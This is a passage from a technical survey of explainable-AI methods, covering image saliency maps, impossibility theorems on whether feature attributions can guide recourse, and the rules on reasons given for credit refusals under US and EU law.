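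Other methods move the neighbourhood to the decision boundary. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, search outwards from the input until they find a point that the model classifies differently, then fit the surrogate around that point. On credit data, their method scored 0.85 for reproducing the model's decisions near each applicant, compared with 0.67 for LIME at its default width and 0.70 at the best width they found. *ABLE* (2025) fits its surrogate to pairs of points on either side of the boundary. Both methods must first find an input that gets a different decision, and that input is already a valid counterfactual, though it may not be plausible or actionable.

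## Why image explanations mark small regions

The best-known image explanations show a bright patch over an animal's face or a few cut-out pieces of a photograph. Plain gradients instead give speckled maps. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels in these maps have such extreme values that the rest can look black unless the software caps those values. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still calls the maps noisy and cluttered. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it is unclear whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

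Integrated gradients also give scattered pixel scores. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) found a mixture of positive and negative scores for "cat" in a photograph of a cat and a dog. Only the totals made sense, positive over the cat and negative over the dog. Their method therefore segments the image in six different ways, then repeatedly adds to the explanation the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area. In a photograph of a leopard, it picked out the face first, which was enough for a correct classification, and the body later. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) also groups pixels into patches, because explanations built from single pixels can be highly fragmented.

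Compact regions, then, come from choices that researchers made after the first gradient maps.

### Superpixels and coarse grids

In a photograph, LIME can only highlight superpixels, the patches that it greys out to test the classifier. SLIC, a common segmentation algorithm, groups pixels using three numbers for colour and two for position. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) explains that this grouping reduces thousands of pixels to a few hundred patches. Ribeiro and colleagues limited each explanation to ten patches. When a network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, the highlighted patches on the fretboard explained the mistake.

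The segmentation algorithm draws these patches without using the classifier. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) therefore treats segmentation as the step that defines which regions LIME can score. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared four segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that the parts LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the algorithm. *XAI-CLIP* (2026) restricts the patches further for medical scans by blanking out everything outside a chosen region of interest, which leaves about 150 patches in a 512 × 512 pixel image. If the model relied on a label at the edge of the scan, outside that region, the explanation could not mark it.

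Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, produces patches for a different reason. A convolutional network processes an image in layers, and its late layers hold coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score y over each feature map Aᵏ to get a weight, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

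αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Z is the number of cells in the grid. In VGG, a widely used image classifier, the last convolutional layer has only 14 × 14 cells. The software stretches this grid over a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, so that each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and then blends neighbouring cells. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe the smooth regions this produces as a side effect of the low resolution. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their map easily locates a cat but is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat". They multiplied it by a finer gradient map to bring out the stripes and pointed ears.

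### Masks with a penalty on size

Other methods search directly for a region whose removal changes the output. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel u a mask value mᵤ between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). Leaving out a refinement, they look for the mask that minimises

f(x, m) + λ₁ · Σᵤ (1 − mᵤ) + λ₂ · Σᵤ ‖∇mᵤ‖^β

The first term is the classifier's score for the class after the deletion, so minimising it favours deletions that stop the classifier from recognising the object. The second term adds up how much of the picture the mask deletes. The third, called total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, which discourages ragged shapes. In a simple version that counts the edges between deleted and kept pixels, the penalty is 40 for a solid square of 10 × 10 pixels and 400 for 100 isolated pixels.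 The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties, and β controls how heavily large differences count.

The size penalty can lead a map to mark part of an object instead of the whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "dog". Deleting the face, 5% of the image, lowers the score to 0.10, and deleting the whole dog, 30% of the image, lowers it to 0.05. The map marks whichever region has the lower sum of remaining score and penalty. If the penalty equals the share deleted, the sums are 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 for the face and 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 for the whole dog, so the map marks the face. If the penalty is a tenth as large, the sums are 0.105 and 0.08, so the map marks the whole dog, even though the classifier is the same.

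Fong and Vedaldi penalised ragged masks because, without such restrictions, the search found deletions that fooled the network instead of removing evidence. One mask had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky but left the pole that should have been deleted. They also shifted the mask slightly during the search and built it from a grid of 28 × 28 cells, which further favours smooth patches. Their maps did poorly on very small objects, and they attributed this to the two penalties.

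Anyone can apply the mask and check how it changes the model's score. For example, another method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but when Fong and Vedaldi blurred the bumper, the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, later objected that the three terms have no common unit, so trade-offs between them have no clear meaning. They instead fix the area, find the smooth mask of that size that best preserves the score, and repeat this for areas from 5% to 80% of the image. The explanation is the smallest area that keeps the score at its original level. For one picture of a porcupine, showing about 15% of the image and blurring the rest produced a higher score than the whole picture. Their method removes the arbitrary weights but still, by definition, looks for the smallest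 sufficient region.

### Tests that reward small regions

Researchers often judge maps by tests that favour compact ones. In the deletion test from *RISE* (2018), a program removes pixels in the order in which the map ranks them and records the class probability. The sooner the probability falls, the better the map scores. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) proposed another test, which crops the image to the tightest rectangle around the highlighted pixels and asks the classifier again:

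score = log(area of crop) − log(probability of the class)

Lower scores are better. A crop of the dog's face that covers 10% of the image and gets a probability of 0.8 scores −2.08. A crop of the whole dog that covers 40% and gets 0.95 has a worse score of −0.86. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) criticises the test for favouring small regions and proposes to reward maps that fill the object's bounding box.

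Some tests favour more spread-out maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds this for RISE's insertion test, which adds pixels to an empty or blurred image. But the preference for small regions persists. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into 64 superpixels and searches directly for the best set of a fixed size, because many applications need only a compact set. It searches for whole sets because some regions matter only in combination, and a ranking built one region at a time can miss them.

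### What replaces a removed region

A program can't delete part of a photograph without putting something else there. Grey, noise and blur are easy to produce, but, like tabular LIME's impossible applicants, the resulting pictures are unlike the training data. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replaced these fillings with generated content. Their method, FIDO, works as follows:

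1. It gives every pixel a probability of being kept, initially 0.5.
2. It draws a batch of masks by making a random choice for each pixel.
3. For each mask, an image-completion network looks at the kept pixels and paints plausible content into the gaps.
4. The classifier scores the completed pictures.
5. FIDO adjusts the probabilities to keep the score high with as few original pixels as possible, and then repeats the process from step 2.

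After 300 rounds, which take about a minute, the probabilities become the saliency map. Chang and colleagues also tried the opposite search, for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the score. This produced more spurious marks, perhaps because the score for "goose" can fall when the picture looks slightly more like any of 999 other classes.

They compared the fillings on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, using a version of the crop test and a test of how often the map's bounding box matched the object's:

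| Method | Crop score (lower is better) | Error in locating the object |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, generated filling | −0.021 | 57.0% |
| FIDO, blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| FIDO, average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.433 | 41.9% |
| Box drawn by a person | 0.392 | 0% |

Generated filling was by far the best at finding a small region that the classifier could still recognise. It was the worst of these methods at locating the whole object. Chang and colleagues had expected this, because FIDO keeps only the pixels that the classifier needs. In one photograph of a fish, those pixels included part of the net around it. They also point out that the quality of the filling depends on the completion network.

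FIDO tries many fillings, but its output is one probability per pixel. The map doesn't record which filling changed the score, and the completion network fills regions to match their surroundings, not to produce the class a user wants. The user learns where the evidence is but still has to guess what to put there. Thakur and Fischmeister (2020), in *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome*, show repainted versions of the marked region, but they keep only those that leave the prediction unchanged, so the user learns which changes won't help.

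### What a region cannot express

*Explaining in Style* (2021) illustrates the gap with a classifier that distinguishes lions from cheetahs. Eye size affects the classifier's output, but a Grad-CAM heat map could only highlight the eyes, and would look the same whether their size, colour or shape mattered. The paper's method, StylEx, generates altered photographs that show which of these matters. In all 76 animal classes that Fong and Vedaldi checked, their masks marked eyes more strongly than feet, but didn't show what about the eyes mattered either.

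Colour and lighting can affect every pixel at once. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which LIME can't explain by switching superpixels on and off. If a picture has 50 equal patches, greying out one leaves 98% of it sepia. A mask method would have to delete most of the picture to remove the tint, and its penalty on mask size discourages that. The useful instruction would be "remove the brown tint", which applies to the whole picture rather than to a particular region.

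A marked patch can usually show where a texture or shape is, but not what it looks like. A mark on a cat's flank, for example, doesn't show whether the stripes should be fainter or further apart. If a leaf classifier depends on how narrow a leaf is, covering almost any part of the leaf changes its outline, so the map marks the leaf without showing that width matters.

Relations between distant parts of an image are even harder to show. A classifier might accept a picture of two red socks because they match. Greying out either sock breaks the match, so a map would mark both. A reader might conclude that both socks need to stay red, when the classifier would also accept two blue socks. The portrait website in the first section poses a similar problem, because its decision depends on the contrast between a person and the background.

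Even when the evidence is local, a map can be too vague to show what went wrong. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) show in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* that maps for a correctly classified Laysan albatross and for one that the model mistook for a frigatebird both highlight the bird. To get more detail, they swap internal features from correctly classified pictures into the misclassified one until the prediction changes. This narrows the comparison, for instance to a head or a wing, but the result is still a set of highlighted regions.

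### When a region is enough

A marked region can be enough if the required change is to remove whatever is there. Suppose a classifier rejects a seller's product photograph because of a watermark in one corner. A map that marks the watermark shows what to change, and the direction and amount are obvious because the seller should remove all of it. The seller can crop the corner or upload a clean copy, then run the classifier again to check.

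Fong and Vedaldi found a less obvious case in a picture of chocolate sauce. Their mask marked a spoon, and covering the spoon lowered the score more than covering the jar of sauce. The training pictures for that class appeared to contain more spoons than jars. A photographer who wanted to avoid that label could try removing the spoon, but the classifier might treat an empty table differently from a blurred spoon.

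Gu and colleagues tested whether masking part of a picture could correct two small models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes report objects that aren't there. A single mask corrected 94.44% of the tested cases for one model and 96.00% for the other. Whoever runs such a model controls the picture it receives, so they can cover a region themselves.

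## Proofs that attributions cannot in general guide changes

In earlier sections, explanations of the hump function and the logistic model led a person in the wrong direction or gave the wrong distance. Two papers from 2022 prove that such failures extend beyond hand-picked examples. Bilodeau and colleagues show that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to reveal even whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Fokkema and colleagues show that no attribution method can always both point to a change that works and give similar advice to similar people.

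### The user's question as a test

Suppose a borrower wants to know whether a higher income would raise the model's score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test, a choice between two claims. The first is that, within a distance δ of the borrower's income, the score is higher on average above that income than below it. The second is that it isn't. The borrower chooses between them by applying a rule to the attribution. Any rule is allowed, even a random one, as long as it uses no other information about the model.

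This question is much easier than the one the borrower needs answered. A correct answer gives the direction of the change, but not its size or whether the borrower would then get the loan.

Two numbers measure how good a rule is. Its specificity is the probability that it answers "up" when "up" is correct, and its sensitivity is the probability that it answers "not up" when that is correct. Both are worst cases, calculated for whichever model in the class gives the rule the most trouble. A borrower who always answers "up" has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%, while a fair coin gives 50% for each. For any rule that ignores the attribution, the two numbers add up to 100%, and Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing. They prove that no rule based on SHAP or integrated gradients can do better:

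specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

### Why the theorem holds

The theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties. One is completeness. The other is linearity, which concerns models that simply add up a separate function of each feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

A method is linear if each feature's score in such a model equals the score that the feature's own function would get by itself. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Together, the two properties determine the score of feature j in any additive model:

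φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − (the average of fⱼ over the baseline)

The score depends on the function's height at the borrower's value and its average height at the baseline. It doesn't depend on the slope at the borrower's value, so two models can slope in opposite directions there and still get the same score.

For example, a borrower earns $5,000 a month and could earn up to $1,000 more or less. The baseline is an applicant who earns $8,000. The table shows three models that use only income. Their scores change linearly between the listed incomes.

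| Model | Score at $4,000 | Score at $5,000 | Score at $6,000 | Score at $8,000 | Attribution at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 |

A raise of $1,000 adds a point under model A and subtracts a point under model B. Both models give income an attribution of +1, so nobody can tell from that attribution alone whether a raise would help. Models A and C are identical at every income the borrower could reach, but their attributions for income have opposite signs.

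The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour for the model near the input, then make the model a straight line further away and adjust its slope until the average over the baseline produces the attribution they want. In a model with many features, linearity lets them adjust each feature separately. They can therefore build one model for which "up" is right and another for which "up" is wrong, both with the same attribution. A rule based only on the attribution must treat both models alike, so making it more accurate on one makes it less accurate on the other.

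The construction needs two assumptions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is considering, or there would be nothing to adjust. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the adjusted ones. Large enough neural networks with ReLU units, a standard type, meet this condition because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

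A bank might require that its score never fall as income rises, which would rule out models A and B. But then the borrower wouldn't need an attribution to know which way to change their income.

The same argument applies to attributions of zero. If model A's score returned to 0 instead of −1 at $8,000, income would get an attribution of zero even though a raise of $1,000 would still add a point. Bilodeau and colleagues mention research on cancer trials by Liu and colleagues (2021), who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that Shapley values alone can't establish this conclusion, though it may still be correct.

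This failure occurs right around the user's input, whereas the poor fit in Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem may be far from it. Considering smaller changes doesn't help SHAP or integrated gradients, because the baseline is still far from the input. This theorem doesn't apply to gradients, because they are not complete, and for any single smooth model they correctly describe the effect of small enough changes.

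### How often the sign is wrong

A rule can fail on one strange model and still work on most others. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average over a simple family of models with one feature:

f(x) = a·xⁿ − x

Here n is fixed and a is drawn from the standard normal distribution. The sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope there between 25% and 50% of the time.

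To see why, take n = 2 and a baseline that is −0.8 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The attribution is 0.36a − 1, which is positive only when a is above about 2.78. For every value of a in between, raising x raises the output but the attribution is negative. With a = 1, for instance, the slope is +1 and the attribution is −0.64. This mismatch occurs in about 31% of the models.

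The published statement of the result restricts only the average of xⁿ over the baseline, but the proof also treats the average of x as zero. A single baseline at x = 0.8 meets the published condition but would give the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. The range of 25% to 50% therefore applies to baselines centred on zero. These are common because analysts often rescale their data to have an average of zero.

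### Experiments on trained networks

Training might produce models for which attributions work better than the theorem guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, covering wine, credit approval, chess endings, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone, and three image datasets, covering handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks on each dataset, with different random seeds, and explained the outputs for 20 test inputs.

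For each feature, they made 20 copies of the input and moved that feature in each copy by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The correct answer was "up" if the average output was higher for the raised copies than for the lowered ones. They read an attribution as "up" whenever its score exceeded a threshold, and they tried 40 thresholds. In a separate task, they used the size of the score to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

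SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but not reliably, and a user could not have told from the attributions when to trust them. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for the slope at an input to predict the effect of a larger change.

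The rule itself accounts for part of SHAP's poor result. It fails on a model as simple as the bank's linear one, where a below-average income gets a negative SHAP value even when a raise would help. The same problem may explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean. No feature can be below its minimum, so with that baseline a positive score means that the output rose, on average, as the feature increased along the path.

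The experiments are therefore mainly evidence against treating the sign of a score as advice on how to change an input. Bilodeau and colleagues chose this rule because published applications use scores this way.

The image results apply more narrowly, because the experiments treated each pixel as a feature and tested ten pixels per picture. People don't usually edit a photograph by brightening one pixel, and the experiments don't show whether an attribution for a whole region would help.

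### Querying the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. They work out how much computation this takes when the question is whether some features affect the output at all.

Suppose the features can change by up to 5%, and the user wants to detect any effect on the output larger than 1%. The calculation needs a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose it moves by at most 1% when no feature moves by more than 1%. If the output has risen by 1% at some point, it must then still be above its starting level everywhere within 1% of that point. For one feature, this gives a window 2% wide in a range of 5%, and a random query lands in it with probability 0.4. With p features, the probability falls to 0.4ᵖ. After n random queries, the chance of having detected the effect is

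1 − (1 − 0.4ᵖ)ⁿ

With one feature, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting a change. A 90% chance takes about 22,000 queries with ten features (Bilodeau and colleagues give roughly 20,000) and about 210 million with twenty. If the largest effect occurs at the edge of the range, part of the window falls outside the range and the search takes longer. The search never gives a false alarm, because the output of a model that ignores the features never changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that relies only on queries can avoid exponential growth in the number of queries.

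However, a borrower who wants to know about income alone needs very few runs of the model. In the experiments, finding the correct answer took 20 runs per feature, or 200 for ten features. Computing the SHAP values for one row of a table took up to 50,000 runs (500 subsets of features times 100 background rows), and the values still did little better than guessing.

A bank can query its model directly thousands of times, but a borrower usually can't. The results also show how the model responds to changes, not which changes the borrower could make, so someone has to supply a list of permitted changes, as with the responsiveness scores that the next section describes.

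Testing a proposed change directly is also useful when the explanation is in words. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations that language models write when a rule system denies someone's request. If an applicant for a benefit has both too high an income and a missing document, an explanation that gives either reason is true, but fixing only that problem leads to another denial. In six of the seven rule systems studied, when several reasons applied, acting on a single correct one almost never reversed the denial. Checking whether the stated reasons were true was nearly useless for detecting this failure in explanations from 20 language models. A strong model did detect it when asked to judge whether acting on the explanation would work.

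### A reply in defence of SHAP

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, reply that tests like those of Bilodeau and colleagues misread SHAP. They compare a SHAP value to the altitude at one point on a hill, which is not enough to determine the slope. They recommend recalculating the SHAP value as one feature varies across its range. In the example with three models, as income increases from $4,000 to $6,000, the SHAP value rises from 0 to 2 under model A and falls from 2 to 0 under model B. These curves distinguish the two models, although the single scores at $5,000 did not.

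They prove that such curves can answer every question of this kind only if the model has no interactions between features. Two features count as interacting if they are correlated and carry the same information, or if they have an effect only in combination. To check whether SHAP is trustworthy on a dataset, they suggest training an additive model and seeing whether it is as accurate as the complex one.

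Two of Enouen and Liu's own datasets fail this check. On hourly bicycle rentals, the additive model left 17.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 6.59% for a neural network, mainly because the effect of the hour differs between working days and weekends. On forest data, the additive model identified the type of tree cover with 72.4% accuracy and the network with 80.4%. They also report a large gap for photographs of birds.

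Their reply corrects a misreading but confirms that a single SHAP value can't show a borrower which way to change an input. The curve is a partial remedy because it requires many SHAP calculations. Anyone who can run the model that many times could vary the borrower's income and look at the output. This would work whether or not the model has interactions.

### Why good advice sometimes has to jump

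Querying the model can find a change that works, but two nearly identical people may get opposite advice. Researchers often want explanations to be robust, meaning that a small change in the input should change the explanation only slightly. Fokkema and colleagues prove that this requirement conflicts with giving useful advice.

They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it always points towards a change that works whenever one exists. More precisely, suppose a person at x can move a distance of at most δ and wants a gain of at least τ. The attribution must then have the form

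φ(x) = α·(y − x), with α > 0

where y is some input within reach that achieves the gain. This is a generous requirement. If several directions work, the attribution may point in any of them, and its length doesn't matter. If nothing within reach works, the attribution may be anything. Fokkema and colleagues define robustness as continuity, so an attribution is robust if it never jumps as x changes.

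Their proof can use the function f(x) = x². The portrait-checking website computes a score of this form, where x is the person's average brightness minus the background's. Suppose a user can change x by up to 2 and needs to raise the score by at least 1.

Moving right by 2 changes the score by

(x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4

which is at least 1 when x ≥ −0.75. Moving left by 2 changes it by

(x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x

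which is at least 1 when x ≤ 0.75. To the left of −0.75, only moving left works, so the attribution has to be negative. To the right of 0.75, only moving right works, so it has to be positive. A continuous attribution can't get from negative to positive without being zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. But everyone in that interval can reach the goal by moving in either direction, and an attribution of zero doesn't point anywhere.

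The conflict arises only if some users could gain enough by moving in either direction. If users could change x by only 0.5, moving right would work only for those at 0.75 or above, and moving left only for those at −0.75 or below. Nobody in between could gain enough, so the attribution could pass through zero there without misleading anyone.

The general theorem covers any reach and any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, except trivial goals that everyone or no one achieves. For each such goal, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and robust. The theorem applies to every attribution method, including LIME and plain gradients, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies only to complete and linear methods.

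SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are always continuous, so each must fail to give recourse somewhere. For f(x) = x², SmoothGrad gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0, even though moving in either direction would raise the output. Fokkema and colleagues test integrated gradients on the bell-shaped function f(x) = e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0. Someone who wants a lower output should move left from x = −1 and right from x = 1, but the attribution is about −0.63 at both points, so it can't show which way to move.

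### The rejected portrait

The portrait website was inspired by one of the researchers, Van Erven, who repeatedly failed to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card without finding out why. The researchers made 53 grey pictures of a simple figure against a background, and a model that accepts a picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the two is large enough. They explained two rejected pictures with LIME, SHAP and gradient methods. For this model, they treated plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients as a single method.

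Darkening the background would have fixed either picture. For one of them, the gradient methods and LIME with its automatic patches both pointed to a change that works. For the other, each map gave every pixel the same score: zero from the gradient methods and automatic LIME, a tiny negative score from SHAP, and a large positive score from LIME with one patch for the person and one for the background. None of these maps would have helped, because brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly doesn't change the contrast. The zero gradients also suggest that the person and the background were about equally bright. This user had the most options, since brightening or darkening either part would have increased the contrast, but the maps showed none of them.

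### Counterfactuals jump too

A counterfactual can also be treated as an attribution by subtracting the original input from the changed one. The nearest valid counterfactual always gives recourse if any is within reach, so by the theorem it can't always be robust.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a model that rejects every point inside a circle of radius 1. The nearest way out is straight away from the centre, so a person slightly to the right of the centre should go right and a person slightly to the left should go left, even though they are almost in the same place. At the centre, every direction is equally good. No attribution can avoid this conflict if the farthest people can move is between 1 and 2 units. If they can move farther, anyone inside can leave in any direction, so a method could always recommend the same one.

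Such a jump doesn't make the advice wrong, because both people get directions that work, but the jump may look arbitrary if they compare them. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse should take priority over robustness when the goal is to help people change a decision.

They also suggest that an explanation could avoid the choice by listing several options or all of them. In the x² example, users between −0.75 and 0.75 would see both "move left" and "move right", and users further out would see only the one that works for them. Neighbouring users would then share at least one option, and nobody would get a meaningless zero.

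An explanation could also describe the change with a more abstract feature. "Increase the contrast" is correct for every rejected portrait, whichever part is lighter. This works only if someone finds a feature that makes the model simple and that users know how to change.

### Which models escape

Neither result applies to linear models. An applicant who knows a feature's average can recover its weight by dividing its SHAP value by their distance from that average. For the two applicants in the first section, the divisions are −2/−1 and 1/0.5, and both give the correct weight of two points per $1,000. An applicant who also knows their score and the approval threshold can work out the raise they need. However, an applicant with exactly the average income gets a SHAP value of zero for income and can't recover the weight from it.

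A linear classifier also allows advice that is both useful and robust. Fokkema and colleagues prove this for any continuous model whose accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between two accepted inputs never passes through a rejected one. Each rejected person then has a single nearest accepted input, which moves smoothly as the person's features change. The portrait model doesn't qualify because it accepts a picture with a much lighter person and one with a much darker person, but rejects some pictures between them. Adding one squared feature to a linear model can also make such advice impossible.

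For other models, the two theorems are weaker than the papers' titles suggest. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions carry no guarantee when the user knows only that the model belongs to a rich class. Attributions may work much better on a particular trained network than on the worst member of that class, as some of the results on tabular data show. Fokkema and colleagues prove only that problem functions exist, although they expect most non-trivial models to cause some difficulty.

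The first theorem also depends on the choice of baseline, because it requires some of the baseline to lie outside the range that the person could reach. Suppose the model uses only income and the baseline is $6,000, an income the borrower could reach. The attribution is then the current score minus the score at $6,000, so it shows exactly how much a raise to $6,000 would increase or decrease the score. But computing it involves running the model at $6,000, which is the same as querying the model directly about the raise.

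### How much a user has to know about the model

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* examines what a user must already know for an explanation to add anything. The paper calls an explanation informative if it lets the user narrow down the model's possible outputs on other inputs more than the prediction alone would. An explanation that meets this minimum standard may still be of little practical use.

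Gradients fail this standard if the user knows only that the model is smooth. For example, a bank's score might be 2x + 0.01·sin(1000x), where x is the borrower's income in thousands of dollars. The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.01 points, but it makes the slope vary between −8 and 12. A borrower who saw only the slope at their own income might conclude that a raise would lower their score, when each extra $1,000 adds about two points. Gradients become informative if the user also knows limits on how steep the model can be and how quickly its slope can change.

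SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative if the maximum depth is known. An input's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can therefore behave in any way on a finite sample of other inputs without changing those values. Collecting SHAP values for any finite number of additional inputs doesn't help.

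Explanations could therefore include facts about the model. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), SHAP values become informative when they come with a guarantee of their stability, although a plot of them can still mislead if the model isn't additive. Limiting how fast the model's output can change is not enough by itself. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models that satisfy such a limit but still have misleading SHAP scores, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds under the same limit.

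Retraining a model can also change its attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. Completeness here describes the ranking, not the sum of the scores. The core argument, which is four lines long and has been checked by the proof assistant Lean, starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on such features to different degrees. For example, if income and savings rise and fall together, a bank could retrain its model on similar data and tell the same applicant that the main factor is now savings instead of income.

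Counterfactuals do only partly better by the standard of *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. A counterfactual that is merely valid shows the model's decision at one point but, for a rich class of models, nothing about nearby points. The nearest counterfactual is informative because it guarantees that no smaller change would work, but the search methods used in practice rarely provide that guarantee. Suppose a borrower learns that the model would approve the loan at an income of $7,000. If they earn exactly that and nothing else changes, they will get the loan, but at $7,050 an erratic model might still reject them.

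## Reasons given for credit refusals that applicants cannot use

Feature attributions usually go to engineers and loan officers, but in American consumer lending they also reach borrowers. Federal law requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), lenders typically find these reasons by computing SHAP or LIME scores for the applicant's features, then converting each of the highest-scoring features into a stock phrase for the refusal letter.

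An applicant who reads "credit utilisation" in such a letter will probably try to use less of their available credit. That may not get them the loan, and for some applicants no change would.

### What American lenders must tell applicants

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act through Regulation B. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state specific reasons or explain how to request them. It can't say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The rule doesn't set a number of reasons, but according to the official comments, more than four are unlikely to help.

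A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". A refusal letter can therefore comply without saying which way a factor would need to change, or by how much. The lender can also list reasons that the applicant can't change, and sometimes must, because it may not leave out any principal reason.

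The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* accepts two methods of choosing the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of all applicants, or with the average points of applicants who barely passed. The reasons are the factors with the largest shortfalls. If the model simply adds up points, these shortfalls are SHAP values with the sign reversed, and the two methods differ only in their baseline.

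The choice of comparison group can reverse the order of the reasons. The bank in the first section gives two points per $1,000 of monthly income and one per year of credit history, and approves at 16 points. The applicant with $5,000 and two years of history has 10 points for income and 2 for history. The average applicant has 12 for each, so the shortfalls are 2 for income and 10 for history, and history comes first. If the comparison is instead with applicants who only just pass, and they average $6,500 and three years of history, the shortfalls are 3 for income and 1 for history, so income comes first.

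The comparison with people who only just passed is more useful to this applicant, because the shortfalls it shows add up to the four points the applicant needs for approval. But if the applicant closed only the larger gap, by raising their income to $6,500, they would have 15 points and be refused again.

In a 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders that use AI or complex credit models not to rely on the checklist in its sample letters if the listed reasons did not accurately identify why they had refused someone. The CFPB withdrew this circular and a 2022 one on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The regulation still requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored. The sample letters also remain, and the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* states that using them properly satisfies the requirement for specific reasons.

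Some states are adding duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This will help applicants whose files contain errors, but a list of correct data doesn't show an applicant which item to change.

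### What European law requires

European law comes closer to requiring a counterfactual. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information she later received suggested that her credit standing was very good, and Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

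In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of such decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it.

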